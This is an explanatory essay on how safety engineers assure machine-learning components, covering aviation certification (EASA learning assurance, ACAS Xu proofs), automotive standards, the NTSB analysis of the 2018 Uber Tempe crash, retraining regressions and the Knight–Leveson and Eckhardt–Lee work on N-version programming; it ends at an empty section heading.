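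The prospects for guarding a language model depend on whether somebody can check its output. If a model writes a program or a plan, a conventional tool can sometimes verify it against explicit rules, and then it doesn't matter how the model produced it. The agent that looks after an electricity company's computers might have to pass each proposed change through a checker that rejects any change exposing a password. That works for hazards the company has identified. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is feasible to identify the hazards of a system with a specific function, but not those of a general-purpose model whose future uses nobody knows. They also hold that language models have no explicit model of the world and are bound to fail often. Other researchers would dispute that, but the case for guards doesn't depend on it, because even an agent that seldom fails would need a guard if nobody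 could justify an upper limit on its failure rate.

### How learning assurance works

The trustworthiness camp starts from the same gap in the evidence and tries to fill it. EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for planned work to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". It is the counterpart of development assurance for conventional software, but it has to replace some familiar kinds of evidence. For instance, testers of flight software measure how much of the code their tests have run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that practically any input exercises every neuron in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve full coverage without providing useful evidence.

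A method from the University of York called AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, sets out the work in six stages. For the pedestrian detector, it would go roughly as follows:

1. The safety engineers work out what the car's safety demands of the detector, given its cameras, brakes and operational domain (the conditions it is designed for).
2. They turn this into requirements that someone can measure. For example, the detector must find at least a certain share of people within 50 metres, and must still do so in rain and low sun.
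3. The developers specify and collect the data. The images must be relevant to the car's cameras, cover the operational domain, carry accurate labels and be balanced, so that night scenes or wheelchair users are not too rare to learn from.
4. They train the network, record their choices and test it on images held back for the purpose.
5. Another team verifies it with data that the developers have never used.
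6. Engineers install it in the car, test it there and make sure that the car can handle its remaining errors.

Each stage produces evidence for the assurance case. The procedure makes it more likely that somebody notices a gap in the data in time to fill it. But the data will include pictures of people behind large sheets of cardboard only if somebody thinks to collect them, or if a broad enough collection happens to include some.

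EASA's version adds these steps to the ordinary development process for aircraft. Engineers usually draw that process as a V, where requirements become more detailed on the way down and tests cover larger parts of the system on the way up. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. The operational domain links the two Vs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes this domain as a key part of the developer's argument, because it defines where the network must work and guides the choice of training data.

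The hardest of EASA's requirements concerns generalisation, which is how well a network performs on inputs it never met in training. Slides by EASA (2024) and its research partners list an objective to "provide quantifiable generalisation guarantees" and another to check them on test data. A simple guarantee comes from a standard result in statistics. If a finished network has error rate e on n random test images that played no part in its development, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate is at most

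e + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With 10,000 images and 95 per cent confidence, the second term is about 1.2 percentage points, so a detector that gets 2 per cent of the test images wrong has a true error rate of at most 3.2 per cent. The guarantee, like any error rate from held-back images, doesn't extend to a city or season missing from the sample. Guarantees derived from the training data and network size, without a separate test, are often far looser.

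EASA also wants evidence of stability, meaning that small changes in the training data don't produce a very different network and small changes in an input don't produce a very different output. Developers must show that the network keeps working in adverse conditions and that nothing changes when they move it from the training computers to the smaller ones on board. Where they cannot fully explain how the network works, EASA expects additional safety measures.

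Between 2022 and 2024, EASA had outside experts look for practical ways to meet these objectives, in a project called MLEAP. The slides report a notable lack of tools for checking whether a data set is complete and representative, and much of the rest depends on that check.

In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw applied EASA's W-shaped process to ADIMA, their system that uses machine learning to identify the devices connected to an aircraft's computers. They met key objectives, although many others did not apply because EASA wrote them for AI that works with people. They then checked ADIMA against the three properties behind Bloomfield and Rushby's account of conventional assurance: correct intent, correct implementation and harmless extras. They found several defeaters, which are reasons to doubt an argument for safety. The case shows that developers can follow much of the process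 and still have unresolved doubts about the network, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

A mathematical proof would address part of Bloomfield and Rushby's objection, because it covers every input in a range, including those that nobody tested. The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that gives drones turning advice. Its developers calculated the advice for a huge number of encounters in advance and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks, totaling less than three megabytes, to imitate the table.

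Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The system chooses among the 45 networks based on the previous advice and how soon the two aircraft will be at the same height. Each network has six layers of 50 units between input and output, and about 13,000 weights.

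Every unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. This makes proofs possible but laborious, as a tiny network shows. Let its input x lie between 0 and 1, and let its output be the sum of two units:

y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. Each unit is at most 1, but that only proves that y is at most 2, so the engineer has to consider two cases separately. If x is at least 0.5, the second unit is zero and y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1. If x is below 0.5, the first unit is zero and y = 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every possible input, so y never exceeds 1.

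Two units could give up to four cases. The 300 units of an ACAS Xu network could give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which no computer could check one by one. In 2017, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that splits a problem into cases only where it has to. They used it to prove, for example, that 42 of the 45 networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. They also found counterexamples to other desirable rules. One rule was that if the aircraft are far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advice or advise "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an encounter in which the network did neither.

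The proof about approaching aircraft is narrower than its description in words suggests. It covers only distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, directions within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, nearly opposite headings and speeds above roughly 960 feet per second. It rules out the advice "clear of conflict" but not advice to turn the wrong way. Proofs of this kind also usually treat the arithmetic as exact, although the aircraft's computer rounds its numbers. Engineers can prove more properties, but they have to think of each one first.

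ACAS Xu is also an unusually favourable case, because the original table defines what the networks should do, and a later hybrid design keeps part of it as a safety net. No such table exists for detecting pedestrians. Nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the images that contain a pedestrian, so researchers usually prove robustness instead. They show that the network's answer for a particular image stays the same when every pixel changes by no more than a small amount. If the network misses the woman with the cardboard in the original image, the proof shows that it also misses her in all the slightly altered ones.

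In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) accept that formal methods can verify networks with few inputs, but not networks as large and complex as self-driving cars need. Since 2022, tools in the field's annual competition have worked on an image classifier with more than 100 million weights, so the number of weights alone doesn't rule out a proof. But the claims being checked concern small changes to particular images. In the 2025 revision, Bloomfield and Rushby still judged that guaranteed robustness had not reached the object detector of a self-driving car. They compare many proofs about networks to static analysis, which can show that a program is free of certain kinds of mistake, such as division by zero. This evidence is valuable, but it doesn't show that the program does its job.

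### Where aviation and road rules stand

Regulators have not settled on either approach. EASA has built its guidance around learning assurance but does not yet rely on it for the most critical functions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency will at first accept only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and it excludes those that need assurance at level A or B. It also does not let developers do less work on a network merely because it is part of a larger system. Of the three cockpit roles that Traverse proposed, only the "advisor", at level C, would meet these initial limits, because the "virtual co-pilot" and the "savior" are both at level B.

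In November 2025, EASA turned its guidance into a first regulatory proposal, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the public had three months to comment. The proposal, a response to the EU's AI Act, covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but not more autonomous systems. EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this framework to particular areas of aviation. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show that EASA's plans up to 2027 also include more kinds of AI and advanced automation.

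The FAA works from individual projects instead. Its first example is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of a slower algorithm. The pilot can ignore the recommendation, so the function needs only level D assurance. Collins described the network, its operational domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could meet the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, regard this as proof that existing processes can certify machine learning. However, it proves this only for a small network that can be compared with a conventional algorithm, in a function whose failure does little harm. Like ACAS Xu, the function does not involve perception.

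The two agencies also differ over what counts as evidence. An international committee is writing a joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, and has given both June and December 2026 as target dates. The first version will cover only levels C and D, because the members could not agree on guidance for A and B. The FAA worries that the draft emphasises the development process at the expense of the finished network. It wants developers to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the network's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the installed network meets them. This comes closer to what Bloomfield and Rushby ask for, because a careful process can still produce a bad network. But the FAA's approach does not settle how to measure error rates low enough for level A.

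Rules for cars use both approaches. A US rule will require automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks by September 2029, which acts as a simple guard whether a person or a computer is driving. On the trustworthiness side, ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, calls for requirements on data and training much like those of learning assurance. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and measurements in service that give early warning when a claim in the safety case no longer holds. For example, if a car is supposed to stay at least a metre from pedestrians, the manufacturer can count how often it comes closer. Too many violations suggest that the sensors or the safety case need attention.

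Car makers also follow a standard for the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which covers harm a vehicle can cause even when all its parts work as designed. Engineers look for situations that could lead to such harm by experimenting with prototypes and simulations. Bloomfield and Rushby describe these experiments as often massive but still incomplete.

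## The case that some AI failures contain no fault

The SOTIF standard exists because a car can hurt someone while every part works as designed. Advocates of guards and of learning assurance disagree about the remedy, but both still assume that a fault causes an error, which then causes a failure. Cases where every part works as designed put this chain in doubt, because it is unclear what the fault was. It is also unclear what counts as a failure if nobody can define the correct output.

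### Correct service without a definition

For the brake controller, a specification gives the right wheel speed for every sensor reading. Nobody has written an equivalent for a pedestrian detector, and Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, doubt that anybody can. They argue that rules capture a human category such as "pedestrian" only in part, and that examples have to supply the rest. A rule that a pedestrian is an upright human figure on foot excludes a child who has fallen over and includes a mannequin. An engineer can revise the rule, but then has to decide whether it covers a person on a scooter or a worker halfway out of a manhole.

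The training set can't replace the specification, because a specification applies to every possible input, including those nobody has thought of, while a training set covers only the images in it. Those images may also include too few dangerous situations, because such situations are rare.

Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much this matters for ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics. The standard listed 83 methods for developing safe software, from coding rules to measures of test coverage. They calculated what share of the verification and testing methods would still apply if the specification were missing, or if nobody could interpret the implementation. They gave double weight to methods that the standard highly recommends.

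| Condition | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but no interpretable implementation | 26% | 97% |

The pedestrian detector has no complete specification, and reviewers can't interpret its weights. By this count, at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply to it. These figures rest on two researchers' judgement of which methods apply, so they don't measure how many more dangerous mistakes would go undetected.

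One panellist, John Meyer, took a more extreme position at a 2023 panel of the International Federation for Information Processing. Di Giandomenico's *Panel on Dependability and Security Challenges* reports that he called the notion of correct or failed service "elusive/nonexisting" for AI-based support systems. The discussion also raised a possible solution, which is to specify only the unsafe behaviour precisely. For example, a car maker can require that the car never hit a solid object above a certain size without having to define a pedestrian. However, such a requirement only defines failure for the car as a whole, so it remains unclear when the detector has failed.

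"Nonexisting" is too strong for the detector. Anyone who looks at the picture of the woman carrying the sheet of cardboard can tell that the network missed her, even without a general definition of a pedestrian. Judging outputs one at a time is enough to count failures, but engineers need a specification to show in advance that a design will produce the right outputs. Meyer's remark fits an agent better. If the electricity company's agent restarts a server to clear an alarm and the restart interrupts a backup, two competent administrators with all the facts may disagree about whether the agent failed.

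The difficulty comes more from the task than from the use of learning. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) examines a learned component that estimates the charge left in a car's battery. Charge is a physical quantity, so engineers can define the correct answer and set a permitted error, as they would for a conventional program.

### Why the car industry separated insufficiencies from malfunctions

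ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, whether the cause is a random hardware fault or a design mistake. It assumes that the description of the intended function is safe. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car hitting a pothole at full speed. If the description doesn't require the car to slow down on a bad road, this is not a malfunction, and the standard doesn't require anyone to consider it.

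ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022), covers what this leaves out. It calls the causes functional insufficiencies and divides them into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the designers asked for, such as the missing rule about potholes. A performance insufficiency is a limit on how well a component does what they asked for, such as a camera that sees poorly in low sun. *Crafting ML components in safety critical systems* (Bondavalli, 2024) traces performance insufficiencies in learned components to inadequate training data, outputs that change too much when the input changes slightly, and confidence scores that don't match the chance of being right.

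Werling and colleagues report that ISO 21448 distinguishes insufficiencies from faults because the two need different measures. In their example, a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and place each one to within a metre. Intensive testing will always turn up violations, because no current perception system meets such a requirement every time. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to resolve every error they find, which would prevent any release if applied strictly to perception. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer instead sets an acceptable level of risk, looks for the scenarios that cause trouble, improves the function, and keeps monitoring it after the cars are on the road.

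The two standards cover separate problems as long as a driver is watching. A lane-keeping system could turn the wheel so hard that no driver could correct it, so engineers add a simple limit on steering force and develop that limit with the greatest rigour under ISO 26262. The driver can correct mistakes that stay within the limit. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer might accept one such mistake every thousand hours, a rate that road tests can confirm.

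This division no longer works when the driver may look away, because the perception system must then be both free of malfunctions and good enough. Werling and colleagues describe the framework behind BMW's first "eyes-off" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. They found that much of the work on faults and insufficiencies was the same, and that keeping two frameworks consistent took extra effort. They also dislike the phrase "safety of the intended functionality" for perception mistakes, since "the intended behavior of the system is certainly not to misdetect a pedestrian". BMW therefore treats hardware faults, software faults, performance limits and gaps in the specification as sources of uncertainty in one estimate of risk. Regulators approved the system, which shows that treating them together can work in a slow, restricted setting.

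Which standard applies to a problem also depends on what engineers already know how to check. ISO excludes airbags and stability control from ISO 21448 because trusted methods exist for them, although an airbag can also have performance limits. Whether a problem counts as an insufficiency is therefore partly a practical decision about which procedure to follow.

The industry has since brought the categories back together for AI. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) supplements both standards. It covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components, and includes a section on chains of cause and effect. According to Werling and colleagues, it still assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into a performance target for the AI component. They say the older standards don't explain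 how to do that for a self-driving car.

### Leveson's argument about interactions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a broader objection for complex systems in general. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she distinguishes accidents in which a component fails from accidents in which components interact dangerously even though each meets its requirements.

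One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999. The most probable explanation is that sensors in its legs registered a jolt when the legs unfolded high above the surface, and the software stored this signal. When the software began checking for touchdown at a height of about 40 metres, it treated the stored signal as a landing and shut down the engines. Engineers knew that unfolding legs could produce such a signal, but the software wasn't required to ignore it. The legs and the software both worked as specified. Running three copies of the software and taking a majority vote wouldn't have helped, because all three would have shut down the engines.

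Leveson concludes that reliability and safety are different properties, because a system can be unsafe even when every part is reliable, and safe even when some parts are not. She treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a program, a person or an organisation, issues commands based on its model of the process it controls, and feedback keeps that model up to date. Accidents happen when the commands fail to keep the system within safe limits, often because the model no longer matches reality. For example, the lander's software modelled the spacecraft as being on the ground when it was not.

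An analyst who follows this approach starts with the controller's commands rather than a list of parts that might break. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. The analyst then works out how the controller could come to do any of these things.

In AI systems, many interactions between components can cause a failure even when no single component appears faulty. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant whose search tool retrieves a relevant but outdated procedure. The language model summarises the procedure accurately but presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong, although no component appears to have failed when examined separately.

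### The crash in Tempe

The Uber crash of March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, involved both an object that the software couldn't recognise and a dangerous set of interactions. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), documents the crash in enough detail to test the vocabulary of faults, errors and failures against it.

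A modified Volvo SUV was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour at night when a woman walked a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software then switched between labelling her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", but never as a pedestrian.

The software used these labels to predict where she would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane, and it treated an object labelled "other" as standing still. It also used an object's previous positions, but discarded them whenever the label changed. Between 5.2 and 2.5 seconds before the impact, the prediction therefore switched between an object standing still and one travelling along the next lane. Neither prediction put her in the SUV's path, but she was walking toward it. Even the correct label might not have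 helped, because the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only from the pedestrian's observed movement, and only if the label stayed the same for long enough.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was partly in the SUV's lane, and the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted that she would be fully in the way, so only hard braking could prevent a collision. Uber had programmed the software to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the pause began.

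When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact, the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had limited how hard the software could brake, and had designed it to brake even less hard if the collision was unavoidable. The SUV hit the woman at 39 miles per hour and killed her. Police calculated that it could have braked at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it would have stopped in about 21 metres, and it was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so it might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

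Two backups could have helped. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The second backup was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car.

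NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The taxonomy's labels fit the steps of the crash as follows:

| Step | Most natural label | Why the label is awkward |
|---|---|---|
| The software never recognises a pedestrian | Failure of the perception software, leading to an error in the car's picture of the road | The NTSB blames the design's neglect of people crossing away from a crosswalk, which doesn't account for the changing labels |
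| It discards her earlier positions | Design fault | The program followed its design |
| It doesn't expect people to cross away from a crosswalk | Specification fault | Uber trained its operators to watch for such people, so it knew of the hazard |
| It suppresses braking for one second | Design fault | The pause served its purpose of preventing needless hard braking |
| Volvo's emergency braking is off | Design fault | Leaving it on without other changes could have caused interference |
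| The operator looks away | Human fault | The NTSB considers such distraction a typical effect of automation |

The collision was a failure and the false prediction of the woman's path was an error, but "fault" is harder to apply. In hindsight, each decision in the table is a fault, because a different decision might have saved her. Beforehand, several of them had a defensible reason, and the danger came from their combination. The NTSB gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

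Leveson's approach describes the combination better, by treating the software and the operator as two controllers of the car. The software withheld braking so that the operator could act, but it gave her no signal that it was doing so. Both controllers had the wrong model of the road, and neither was braking in the critical second.

Even so, the crash is weaker evidence against the older framework than it seems. Most of the steps that led to it came from ordinary design decisions, which Uber could identify and reverse. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changed, allow for people crossing anywhere, and brake at once in an emergency. It also left the Volvo system on and put a second person back in the car. Engineers would have found no such rules to change in an end-to-end network that runs from camera to steering. The wrong labels are harder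 to trace to a design decision. The NTSB holds that the software didn't label the woman a pedestrian because its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Even if that is right, it doesn't explain why the software labelled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software recognised her 4.5 seconds before the impact, but that result doesn't show whether the new version had become worse at recognising other people.

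### Repair by retraining

When a programmer corrects the wrong sign in the brake controller, a reviewer can trace which calculations use that line and retest them. But retraining the detector may change every weight, so its output for any image could change.

A lower error rate doesn't rule out new mistakes. Suppose the old detector gets 200 of 10,000 test images wrong and the retrained one gets 150 wrong. The retraining may have fixed 50 errors and introduced none, or fixed 120 and introduced 70. The error rate falls from 2 to 1.5 per cent either way, but in the second case the new detector gets 70 images wrong that the old one got right. Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call these negative flips and reduce them by training the new network to agree with the old one, especially where the old one was right. Developers can also compare the two networks image by image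 before release, but this finds negative flips only among the images they have.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) measured regressions of this kind by putting the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked to. The June version was better at questions that require combining several pieces of information, and it answered fewer sensitive questions.

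OpenAI had not published what it changed between the versions, so the experiment can't link the fall to a particular repair. It does show that an update can make a model better at some tasks and much worse at another that seems unrelated. A user who had tested the March version on prime numbers would have had no reason to expect the change.

Pan and colleagues want engineers to treat retraining as a repair in the sense of reliability engineering. Evidence about a system would then expire when its model, data or tools change, and engineers would have to retest whatever the change affects. For the brake controller, this may mean only a few tests. For a retrained network, nobody can say which behaviour the change has left unchanged, so engineers would have to retest everything the network does. They extend the rule to systems that modify themselves, where every change that the system keeps would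 count as a repair and need fresh approval, which would be a heavy burden if the system changes itself every day.

### A design fault with no known location

Under the 2004 taxonomy, such failures can still be classed as containing faults. The taxonomy includes specification faults and development faults, and a fault doesn't have to have been found to count. Ordinary programs contain undiscovered mistakes for years. On this reading, the lander's missing requirement was a specification fault, and Uber's rule for discarding positions was a development fault. The detector's trouble with cardboard is also a development fault, somewhere in the choice of data, network or training procedure. ISO's "insufficiency of specification" is nearly the same as the taxonomy's specification fault.

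Participants in the 2023 panel disagreed about whether training data and the training process are part of the system. The reply holds either way, because under the taxonomy, development mistakes are faults wherever they arise.

Calling the detector's weakness a design fault is legitimate. Error detection and fallbacks still work, because they don't depend on knowing the fault. The label also rightly discourages relying on identical copies of the network, and it encourages investigators to keep looking for decisions that somebody could have made differently, of which there were several in Tempe.

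But engineers can't use the new label to work out where to make a correction or how to confirm that it worked. They also can't predict when the fault will cause trouble. An engineer who finds the sign error in the brake controller knows that it matters on ice, but one who knows that the detector missed a woman with a sheet of cardboard doesn't know whether it would also miss a man with a mattress. Engineers can't count such faults either. Failures to detect people behind cardboard, mattresses and umbrellas might count as one fault or three, so an estimate of how many faults remain has no clear meaning.

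Some mistakes may not come from a fault in the network. If a distant pedestrian occupies four dark pixels, the image may not contain enough information to distinguish a person from a post. Developers can make the detector report more of these doubtful cases as people, but then the car will brake for more posts. Retraining cannot remove that trade-off. The designers can still be blamed for choosing that camera or that speed, but if a fault is any decision where a different choice would have prevented the failure, every accident contains many faults, and the word no longer helps an engineer decide what to repair.

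Leveson's objection still applies after the relabelling. Designers who put protection around a part that may fail are assuming that they know which part to protect and that the protection won't create new hazards. Uber's car had an independent emergency brake, but the company had turned it off because it and the self-driving system interfered with each other. Before the brake could serve as a backup, engineers had to move Uber's radars to another frequency and decide which system's braking command should take priority.

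## Why redundant versions fail together

A second copy of the pedestrian detector shares the first one's weaknesses, so the car maker might instead have two teams build different networks and hope they miss different pedestrians. Software engineers began trying this with conventional programs in the 1970s, and their results are the best starting point for judging redundant learned components.

### N-version programming

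In 1977, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming. N teams each write a complete program from the same specification, without talking to each other. All N programs then run on the same inputs, and a voter passes on the majority's output. Any mistake in the specification reaches every team, so the method mainly protects against mistakes the teams make themselves.

Avižienis called it a "fundamental conjecture" that developing software versions separately would make similar errors in two or more of them unlikely. Engineers who wanted numerical estimates often made the stronger assumption that the versions fail independently, which would let them apply von Neumann's voting formula to software.

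Some advocates concluded that each version could be less reliable than a program running alone would need to be, and someone even suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. Others proposed running two versions on huge numbers of test inputs and accepting any output they agreed on. This avoids having to calculate the right answers, but it misses every mistake that both versions share.

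### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read up to 100 simulated radar echoes, check 15 conditions (such as whether some of the echoes fit inside a circle of a given size), and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

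Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar. If such events occurred every ten minutes, a million would take about twenty years.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, the average program failed on 0.07 per cent of the inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

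Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic. But the cosines of 0 and 1 degree are 1 and 0.99985, and a program that ignores small differences can treat the two angles as equal. More than one student remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero, but forgot that the same is true at 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification. The shared faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so contact between classmates can't explain them. The students also largely agreed about which parts of the problem were hardest.

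Voting still helped. Averaged over the possible groups of three programs, a majority vote failed on about 0.004 per cent of the inputs, making it about 17 times as reliable as the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600 times. Reliability also varied widely between groups. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

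### The dispute with Avižienis

Avižienis and three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) criticized the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The critics mainly complained that the students had not followed a rigorous process. The students had worked alone on a small class project, with no common development standard, and Avižienis conjectured that a proper process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed his published method, and that the 200 tests were only an entry check after the students' own testing. The students' programs also failed far less often than those in the only UCLA experiment with a published failure rate for single versions, which averaged 27 per cent. Knight and Leveson conceded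 that this comparison may be unfair, because the UCLA team may have deliberately chosen difficult inputs.

The critics also cited a later UCLA study, in which six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't measure independence, because programs can fail on the same input through different faults. Many of the coincident failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. The UCLA specification also prescribed the algorithms in detail, which left the teams little room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

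A third objection concerned the definition of failure. If two of three programs give different wrong answers, the voter finds no majority and can report a problem instead of passing on an error. Knight and Leveson counted this as a failure because the system doesn't deliver its output, but their critics did not. The critics' definition is reasonable for systems that can stop safely. Swedish State Railways, for example, ran two programs for its signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever the programs disagreed. Flight controls can't stop safely, so Knight and Leveson's definition suits them better.

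The critics were right that the experiment was small. The programs averaged 554 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson themselves said that the result might not extend to other programs, and they did not claim that N-version programming never works. However, none of the critics' studies had tested whether failures were independent. Avižienis dismissed such work as "premature preoccupation with numerical results", which is a weak defence of a method he was already recommending for commercial aircraft.

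### How hard demands defeat a vote

Eckhardt and Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that two teams can make the same mistakes without influencing each other, just because some inputs are harder than others.

Consider all the programs that a team might write from a given specification, each with some probability that the team writes it. For any demand x, let d(x) be the probability that a program chosen at random in this way fails on x. An easy demand has a d near zero, and a demand that half of all such programs get wrong has a d of 0.5. Now choose two programs separately. Since neither choice affects the other, the probability that both fail on x is

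d(x) × d(x) = d(x)²

In service, nobody knows which demand will come next, so the probability that both fail is the average of d(x)² over all demands, weighted by how often each occurs. If E stands for this average and Var for the variance, which measures how much d differs from one demand to another, then

P(both fail) = E[d²] = E[d]² + Var(d)

The first term on the right is the figure independence predicts. The second is never negative, and is zero only if practically every demand is equally hard. So when difficulty varies, programs that teams develop in complete isolation will still fail together more often, on average, than independence predicts.

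Two programs can fail independently on every particular demand and still not fail independently overall, because a failure of the first program is evidence that the demand is hard, which makes a failure of the second more likely. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than the 0.25 that independence would give.

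The effect can be much larger than that. Suppose d is 0 on 99 per cent of demands and 0.5 on the other 1 per cent. A single program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.005² = 0.000025. But they fail together only on the hard demands, where the probability is 0.5² = 0.25, so the true figure is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, a hundred times higher. The difference, 0.002475, is the variance of d.

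A two-out-of-three vote does even worse. On a hard demand, each program is wrong half the time, and so is the majority. The vote therefore fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, as often as a single program, and adding more programs doesn't change this.

What matters is how the failures are spread. In each row below, a single program fails with probability 0.005:

| Hard demands | d on a hard demand | Two programs fail together | Two-out-of-three vote fails |
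|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 0.000075 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0014 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 0.625% | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.0056 |

An engineer who knows only the failure rate of a single program can't tell which row applies. In the last row, the vote is worse than a single program, because most programs get the hard demands wrong and outvote the few that get them right. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting does at least as well as a single program, on average, if no demand defeats more than half of the possible programs. Even then, the designer may need many more versions than if failures were independent. In one of their examples, a single program fails with probability 0.0002 and no demand defeats more than a tenth of the programs. Getting the failure probability below 10⁻⁹ would take five versions if failures were independent, but it takes 17.

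Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of d and chose the distributions in their examples because they seemed reasonable. Their formula also describes the average over all the pairs of programs that teams might write, so a particular pair could fail on entirely different demands. Estimating d for a real project would require commissioning many programs and running them all on the same demands, which is practical only in an experiment.

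### Methods with different weaknesses

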